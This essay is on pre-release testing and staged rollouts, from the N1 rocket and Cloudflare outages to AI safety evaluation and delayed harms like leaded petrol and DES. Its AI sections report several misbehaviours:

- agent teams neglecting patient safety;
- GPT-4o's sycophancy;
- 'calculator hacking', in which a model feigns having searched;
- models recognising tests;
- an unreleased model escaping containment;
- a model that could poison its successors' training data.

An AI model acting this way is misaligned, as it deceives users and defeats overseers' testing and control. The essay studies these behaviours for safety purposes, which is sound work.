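The Soviet Union built the N1 to send cosmonauts to the Moon. Its first stage had 30 engines, and engineers never fired the complete stage on the ground. A test stand would have been expensive and slow to build, and some of the engines' valves worked only once, so firing a stage would have used up its engines. Instead, they fired two engines from each batch of six. If both worked, they installed the other four on a rocket without test-firing them.

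If each engine has a 99% chance of working, all 30 will work on only 74% of flights. The designers allowed for this with a control system that could shut down a faulty engine and the one opposite it, to keep the thrust balanced. But this could work only if one engine's failure did not disable the others or the control system.

All four flights failed while the first stage was running:

- In February 1969 a fire broke out near the engines, and the control system shut all of them down.
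- In July 1969 an engine exploded just after lift-off. The control system shut down all but one of the others, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad.
- In June 1971 swirling exhaust from the engines made the rocket roll faster than its steering could correct.
- In November 1972 the six central engines shut down as planned, but this probably sent a surge of pressure through the fuel lines, and the stage broke up seconds before it was due to separate.

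The Soviet government halted the programme in 1974. Firing the whole stage would probably have exposed the fires, the mistaken shutdowns and the pressure surge, but it might have missed the roll, which depended partly on the air flowing around the rocket in flight.

NASA did fire complete first stages of its Saturn V Moon rocket on the ground, and it never lost a Saturn V in flight. But the American programme also had far more money, and the Saturn V's first stage had only five engines. Ground firings also did not reveal every problem. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length and two second-stage engines shut down early.

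### Groups of AI agents

Developers usually test whether an AI model behaves safely by running one agent at a time. A company that then deploys agents in groups is relying on a component test. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

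With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. That is about 16 more missed cases among the 28 sepsis patients in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its result on another.

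The transcripts suggest that when the system was split into parts, agents took less responsibility for the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, and less likely to fix a harm they had noticed. Once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. This suggests that these behaviours account for much of the gap but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't control them. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap.

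Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, so the remedy may not work as well with other models.

Those teams had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user while sharing a resource, and compared them with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios in four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, with agents that could message one another:

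| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

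In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent placing the order often hadn't yet read the message with the request.

Small teams were a poor guide to large ones. In the computing setting, as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason. Adding a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first helped the Claude teams outperform the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen, so a developer who tested this remedy only on small teams would have overestimated it.

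Groups sometimes do better. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams succeeded 95% of the time across all clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for the coordinator.

An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why testing agents separately is not enough. Groups of nine agents shared a resource, and each agent's prompt included a number. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, grouped differently. With the model Sol, groups with matching numbers completed an average of 5.12 out of eight jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. Testing one agent at a time could not have predicted this difference, because the prompts would have been the same for both conditions.

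### Load tests, scale models and capacity limits

The most direct remedy is to test the complete system at the highest load it will face, as the 2,000 volunteers did on the Millennium Bridge. This can be expensive. Running a team of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

A smaller test can still be useful if engineers measure how much margin remains before failure. Half the critical number of walkers cancels half of a bridge's damping. Engineers could time how long a sway takes to die out with 40 people on the bridge and then with 80, and estimate the crowd size at which it would no longer die out. This works only if they already know that damping is the quantity to measure, and if each extra walker has about the same effect.

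Scale models are similarly limited because they can't reproduce every effect at once. A ship model at 1/25 scale has to move at a fifth of the ship's speed to make waves of the right shape, but at 25 times the ship's speed to reproduce the water's friction. Engineers match the waves and calculate the friction separately. A model also has to include whatever causes the failure. After the Millennium Bridge closed, researchers reproduced the instability with people walking on a platform hung from cables, but a model without walkers would not have swayed. For computer systems, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulators and emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable to metastable failure.

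An operator who can't test the full load can keep the load within the tested range. The trust that runs the Clifton Suspension Bridge now closes it at peak times during Bristol's balloon festival. Computer engineers often cap retries at a share of all requests. In the earlier example, a 5% cap would hold the load at 294 requests a second, low enough for the system to recover, but a 10% cap would allow 308 and the overload would continue.

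Capacity limits can be wasteful. Without a cap on retries, the system in that example would have to stay below 150 requests a second to be safe, which would leave half its capacity idle. Limits also work only if the operator controls the load, which is difficult in an emergency. During the blackout of 2003, New Yorkers leaving Manhattan on foot packed the Brooklyn Bridge until it swayed. In Cambodia in 2010, more than 7,000 people crowded onto a bridge during a water festival. When it swayed, they panicked, and hundreds died in the crush.

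## Gradual release of software and AI models

An operator who can't test a full crowd in advance can admit people a few at a time. Software companies do this routinely, because they can send a new version to a small share of users and withdraw it within minutes. They call this first step a canary release, after the birds that miners once carried to warn of poisonous gas. They then give the new version to more users in steps, as long as the results so far look acceptable.

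### How a canary release works

Suppose a company with 10 million users has a new version of its app. It randomly picks 10,000 users to receive the new version and another 10,000 as a control group that keeps the old one. Crashes rise and fall for unrelated reasons, such as a busy evening or trouble at a phone network. If they rise equally in both groups, the new version is probably not the cause.

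The company sets a stopping threshold before it starts. If 1% of users have a crash on an ordinary day, about 100 users in each group should have one. The difference between the groups varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14. The company decides to stop if at least 30 more users have a crash in the canary group than in the control group, which happens in about 2% of harmless releases.

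If the new version raises the crash rate to 1.5%, the canary crosses this threshold about 90% of the time. If the rate rises only to 1.1%, the canary crosses it about 8% of the time, although at full release that small rise would mean 10,000 extra crashes a day. A lower threshold would catch more faults but would also stop more harmless releases. Teams usually watch many measurements at once, which makes false alarms more common. If a team watches 20 independent measurements, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, about a third of harmless releases will set off at least one alarm.

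Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault affects one user in 50,000, the chance that a canary of 10,000 users contains even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 18%.

By the rule of three, the company would need about 150,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Even if the canary contains a case, it will be one crash among about 100 ordinary ones, so the comparison with the control group won't reveal it, and somebody will have to notice that one crash report looks different from the rest.

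As the company widens the release, the fault becomes easier to find but also affects more people:

| Share of users | Users with the new version | Expected number affected | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 200 | Almost 100% |

If the company notices the fault at the 10% stage, about 20 people have suffered from it instead of 200. A staged rollout therefore limits the damage from faults that the canary was too small to reveal, but only if the company waits long enough at each stage for a fault to show. Some faults, such as overload from retries, may not show until the last stages, however long the company waits at the early ones.

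To roll back, the company returns everyone to the old version. This is simple if the old version still works, but the new one may have rewritten stored data in a form the old one can't read. Engineers have to plan for that before the release starts.

### Cloudflare's outages

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for its customers' websites through data centres in hundreds of cities. Its *Code Orange* (2025) describes how it releases new software. Each service's team defines which measurements indicate success or failure, how to widen the release, and what to do if a step fails. Employees get the new version first, then growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If a step fails, the system automatically rolls the release back.

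Until 2026 Cloudflare did not release configuration changes gradually. These changes to the settings that control how its software behaves reached 90% of its servers within seconds, which was useful against attackers. On 18 November 2025 an automatic update to its bot detection system went out worldwide, and the software that read the update failed. Cloudflare's network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, engineers changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly found weakness in React, a popular software framework. That change stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

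A canary would probably have caught both faults, because they immediately broke traffic for many customers. Cloudflare also found that its engineers took too long to fix the problems once they knew about them. Its security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down.

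Cloudflare finished its repairs in 2026, somewhat after its end-of-March target. It reports that a new system called Snapstone now releases configuration changes gradually "in most cases", with monitoring and automatic rollback. If the software can't read new settings, it keeps using the old ones. If it has no usable old ones, it either lets traffic through with reduced functions or blocks it, whichever would do less harm. Engineers also set up backup access to 18 important services and rehearsed using it on 7 April with more than 200 people.

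Cloudflare says that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected the fault. That is plausible because the fault was so sudden and severe. Releasing changes to free customers first protects the most critical customers, but if free customers use fewer features, a fault in a feature that only large companies use can pass the early stages unnoticed.

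The company also wrote new coding rules, has AI reviewers check code against them, and says the rules would have stopped both faults before release. But it wrote them after engineers had learned from the outages which coding habits were dangerous.

### A fault that appeared on other people's machines

In January 2026 another Cloudflare fault got almost all the way through a gradual release. The company runs 1.1.1.1, a public service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. When a name is an alias for another name, the answer contains an alias record as well as an address. An update meant to save memory placed some alias records after the addresses. Most software accepts either order, and the 1987 standard is ambiguous about which is correct. But some widely used code reads the records in sequence and found no address when the alias came last.

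According to Cloudflare's report on the fault, the update had been in a test environment for four weeks. The worldwide release began late on 7 January and reached 90% of servers nearly 18 hours later. About 40 minutes after that, the company declared an incident and started to roll back the update.

The gradual release probably failed to stop the fault because Cloudflare's servers were working normally. They sent complete answers on time, and the failures happened on other people's machines. A larger canary would have helped only if more users had complained sooner. A better remedy is to run common client programs, including old ones, against the canary servers and check whether they can still find websites.

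### Why a user trial missed GPT-4o's flattery

Measurements from users can mislead too. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It endorsed bad ideas, encouraged anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update within days.

According to OpenAI, the update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company trusted the evaluations and trial results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

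The trial could not have exposed the fault, because people tend to like agreement and so give a flattering model good ratings. A trial with a million users would have given the same result more precisely. The training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. The user trial therefore shared an assumption with the training, as Boeing's fatigue test shared one with the design of the 737.

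In this case an informal review did better than the trial. A stopping rule based on user ratings also needs a measurement that flattery can't improve, such as how often the model agrees with plainly false statements.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a way to estimate how a model will behave in use before the public gets it. Researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, delete the last reply, and have the new model write another. An AI grader then looks for particular kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast. After the release, the researchers check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations.

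The company tested the method on several releases in its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7.

OpenAI's announcement says that rare errors can be "roughly 10x larger". The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that one forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the one that runs ChatGPT. Without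 those differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

A simple alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones that matter most for a release decision. But a developer learns which behaviours these are only after the release, so a forecast of a large increase could be a real warning or a fault in the simulation.

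The method has a clear advantage over tests that researchers write themselves, because models often recognize those tests and may behave differently. When asked whether conversations came from a test, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of the traditional test conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Agents, which use tools and change files, are harder to simulate. If researchers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could do the damage they are trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the responses of those systems. At first, an AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the second model had access to the original code and to records of past responses, the judge chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

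The simulation can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 5,000 times a day. The simulation also replays conversations people had with an older model, so it can miss problems that arise when people discover what the new one can do.

The method might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, since it doesn't depend on whether users like a reply. But the researchers would have needed a grader for sycophancy, or an automated search that identified it as a new behaviour. OpenAI runs such a search, and found in retrospect that it would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

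### Limited releases in 2026

AI companies have also restricted who can use their strongest models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small number of users, and Google followed in September with Gemini 4 Argon. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that only vetted cybersecurity experts could use Gemini at first, to prevent misuse by hackers. This can give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

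A canary group, the users who get a release first, should resemble the rest of the users, but a company picks vetted experts because they are unlike the people it fears will misuse the model. A month without misuse by the experts is therefore almost no evidence of how the public would use it. The experts can still find faults in the model itself.

Restricting public access also doesn't address risks inside the company. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, points out that a model can do harm while only its developer uses it, and that someone could steal its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) accordingly treats internal use as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring.

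Two companies have slowed training, the stage before release. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, which means getting it to behave as people intend. It moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).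 Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

News reports differ on what Anthropic paused. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, not a delay in training.

### Waiting periods before internal use

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a law that would add a waiting period to the rollout of AI models. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve later models. The waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can understand or check them. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

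A 14-day wait can be judged as time for testing or as a way to slow progress, but it is short for testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and 14 days include only 10 business days. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, annawang (2026) suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear. Under this plan, the developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor so that nobody could quietly replace the tested version. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

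The proposed waits would slow progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are very uncertain, and they all come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their broad agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

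Critics want much more than 14-day waits between models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models will lead to a system that nobody can stop. Six waits would then add 84 days, and Häggström argues that a company in that position should stop unconditionally. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

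Like the pilots discussed earlier, a waiting period of any length is more useful if it can change a decision. If a company will deploy the model on day 15 whatever it finds, waiting only delays deployment.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days, which would make public use part of the test. Patel argues that a model too poorly controlled for public use is certainly too dangerous to build the next one. Brinton makes a similar case in *If it's not safe for the public* and adds that public release would let outsiders see how far AI has progressed.

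Millions of users would try things that no test team had thought of. But Patel also suggests that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals couldn't use it to catch up. The public would then not test the model on the work that worries Patel most. Public release is also dangerous if a model can help people make biological weapons. A company could reasonably let closely monitored staff use a model before releasing it to strangers who are trying to get around its safeguards. Patel replies that safeguards too weak to stop those strangers are also too weak to monitor a large group of AI agents inside the company.

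### What a rollback cannot undo

If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can switch every user back to the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Researchers at Anthropic say that if tests show signs of misalignment, they would go back further, undoing the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and trying again. Both remedies depend on the company controlling every copy of the model.

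Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them. Taking the files down prevents some new downloads, but existing copies still work, and people can retrain them to remove the safeguards. The developer cannot recall stolen weights either.

Developers can release an AI model in stages. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, the largest nine months after the smallest. But smaller versions may lack the abilities that make the largest one dangerous. Developers can also offer a model through their own servers before publishing the weights, but people then use it with filters and monitoring that they could remove once they have the weights.

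A rollback also does not undo the effects of past use. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not reverse any decisions people had made on the new version's advice. Internal use could have effects that are harder to find. Patel worries that an untrustworthy model could poison the training data for its successors, or leave weaknesses in the test environments meant to contain them. Withdrawing the model would not fix either problem, so the company would have to trace everything it had worked on, and might have to retrain the later models from clean data.

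## Harms that appear decades after a technology spreads

A staged rollout can't reveal a harm that takes longer to emerge than the stages last, and by the time the first cases appear, the product may have spread to far more people.

### How far use spreads before anyone is ill

Suppose 1,000 people start using a new product, use doubles every two years, and the harm appears 20 years after a person starts. When the first users fall ill, use has doubled ten times, so it has grown by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about a million people. In general, if the latency (the time between an action and the appearance of its harm) is *L* and use doubles every *D* years, use grows by a factor of

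2^(L/D)

before the first harm shows. If use doubled every five years instead, the factor would be only 16.

If only about one user in 1,000 has used a product for 20 years, a harm that takes 20 years to appear would have injured about 0.1% of users so far, even if it eventually injures everyone.

Rarer harms take longer to find. If the product harms one user in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 long-term users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case (the rule of three). Reaching that number takes about three more years, and by then 3 million people use the product. If a short exposure is enough to cause the harm, about 3,000 of those 3 million will eventually fall ill even if sales stop that day.

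Waiting at every stage for delayed harms to appear would solve the problem, but very slowly. A rollout that grows tenfold at each step needs four steps to get from 1,000 users to 10 million. If an illness takes 20 years to appear, waiting that long before each step would make the rollout last 80 years. With one-year waits, the rollout would take four years and finish 16 years before the first user falls ill.

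### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops petrol from igniting too early in an engine. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered this use for it, and it went on sale in 1923. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chemistry professor named Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably stay near the ground on busy roads. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that the company had no experimental data.

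In 1924 at least 11 workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and the government called a conference for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the public would be poisoned so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, answered that 27 months of public use should already have revealed any poisonings.

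A committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked for the research to continue. The government did not continue it, and for the next 40 years the companies that profited from the additive carried out or paid for all the studies of it.

Much of the delay therefore came from missing comparisons rather than from the time lead takes to cause harm. Lead can damage a child's brain within a few years, but nobody was comparing children's lead levels with their intelligence. The industry's main scientist, Robert Kehoe, also had no unexposed people to study. He found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that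 these levels were typical but not natural. He and his colleagues showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe's comparison groups had been exposed too.

In 1979, Needleman and other researchers reported that, among more than 2,000 children, those with more lead in their milk teeth had IQs about 5 points lower. Nobody could notice such a loss in one child, but it matters across a population. If IQ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, lowering the average from 100 to 95 more than doubles the share of people below 70, from 2.3% to 4.8%.

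American regulators began phasing out leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, and the phase-out provided further evidence. Between 1976 and 1980, lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. They replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and they would have passed any ordinary safety test because they hardly react with anything. By 1974 manufacturers were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

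That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out on paper that this stability was the danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so over many years they drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reactions unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 because of this argument, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs.

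In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by about 40% in roughly a decade. They could see the change because the station had measured ozone since the 1950s. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica. Models then forecast a slow worldwide loss and left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds.

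Some scientists thought winds had moved the ozone elsewhere. In September 1987 a NASA aircraft flew into the hole, and its measurements showed that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rose. That same month, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, before scientists had published the result.

Reasoning on paper therefore gave 11 years' warning, which was valuable because the harm is slow to reverse. One common CFC stays in the air for about 100 years on average, so more than 80% of it would remain 20 years after emissions stopped. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s.

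### DES

The British biochemist Charles Dodds made diethylstilbestrol (DES), a cheap synthetic oestrogen, in 1938, and doctors prescribed it to prevent miscarriages. Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* estimates that five to ten million pregnant women and their fetuses had been exposed to it by 1971.

The early warnings about DES came from animal studies. By 1940, Antoine Lacassagne had reported breast tumours in male mice given the drug, and researchers at Northwestern University had found abnormal sexual development in the offspring of rats given it during pregnancy.

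Four clinical trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug prescribed during pregnancy, worked (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011, *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*). Those trials could not have revealed a cancer that appears when the exposed child is nearly grown up. But any benefit in pregnancy would have shown within nine months, and the lack of one was reason enough to stop prescribing DES, though its use only declined.

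In the late 1960s Arthur Herbst and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital saw several young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer the hospital had never recorded in a woman under 50. They compared eight patients with 32 women born at the same hospitals within a few days of them. The Clinical Times reports that seven of the patients' mothers had taken the drug DES, and none of the other women's mothers had. If the drug were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that all seven exposed women were among the eight patients would be about one in 2.3 million. Herbst's team published the result in 1971, and American regulators acted against the use of DES in pregnancy that year.

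Such a small study could be convincing because the cancer was so rare. The commoner harms took much longer to establish. Hoover and colleagues combined decades of records on 4,653 exposed daughters and 1,927 unexposed women:

| Outcome | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Preterm delivery, among women who gave birth | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Early menopause | 5.1% | 1.7% |
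| Breast cancer from age 40 | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Clear-cell adenocarcinoma | 0.1% | No cases |

Infertility and preterm birth have many causes, so a doctor who saw one more case had no reason to suspect a drug that the patient's mother had taken. If DES had not also caused a very unusual cancer, its other effects might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Ways to learn sooner

Animal studies can reveal long-term harms sooner, because a rat lives for only two or three years. For DES, they gave about 30 years' warning. But they can also raise false alarms. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears irrelevant to people. A poorly designed study can also give false reassurance. A 1924 US government report found no danger to the public from leaded petrol, but critics objected that the study had used too few animals for too short a time.

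Researchers can also follow the first users closely. Records from one of the DES trials were good enough for researchers to trace 338 exposed daughters and 298 unexposed ones more than 20 years later. Such follow-up shortens the time between the first harm and its discovery, but not the delay between exposure and harm, so it protects more people if use grows slowly. It also requires a group that stays unexposed, which was no longer possible with lead once it had spread everywhere.

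Monitoring after approval works best for harms that are rare but appear quickly. In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against swine flu. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, report that about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. By then, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. It affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed at least 300,000 people for a 95% chance of including one case. If the disease had taken 20 years to develop, monitoring would not have detected it in time to stop the programme.

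A biological marker, such as lead in the blood, can show a problem years before illness does. In the 1970s, doctors examining women who had been exposed to the drug DES in the womb found that some had abnormal vaginal tissue, a sign of an earlier and larger dose. These women later had higher risks than other exposed women for nine of the 12 outcomes that Hoover and colleagues studied. Markers are less reliable for deciding that a treatment is safe.

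### When the marker improved and more patients died

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors thought suppressing these beats would save lives because an extra beat can turn into a fatal heart rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats well.

A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. It was too small to show an effect on deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's public record. With about 100 patients in each group, even a drug that doubled the death rate from 5% to 10% would cause only about five extra deaths, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

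CAST began in 1987. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. The final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, appear in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992, also because of higher mortality.

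The drugs' effect on deaths combined whatever they achieved by suppressing extra beats with whatever else they did to the heart, but the marker measured only the suppression. The statistician Ross Prentice argued in 1989 that a marker can replace the real outcome only if it captures the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. To know whether it does, researchers usually need trials that measured both the marker and the outcome, which they won't have for a new kind of product.

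A worsening marker is therefore a better reason to stop than an improving one is to continue. But CAST doesn't show that markers in general are useless. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied even CAST's findings on flecainide to patients with quite different heart conditions.

### Does precaution block harmless technologies?

The histories of lead, CFCs and DES all favour early action, but people tell them because the warnings proved right. The same is true of the case studies in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. The second volume (2013) includes Hansen and Tickner's review of needless precaution.

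That review builds on work by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: regulators had acted, and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner list the cases as follows:

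| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu vaccination, warning labels on saccharin, limits on irradiating food to kill germs, and extra planting of maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and colleagues conclude that worry about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Ozone loss was among the cases that critics had dismissed.

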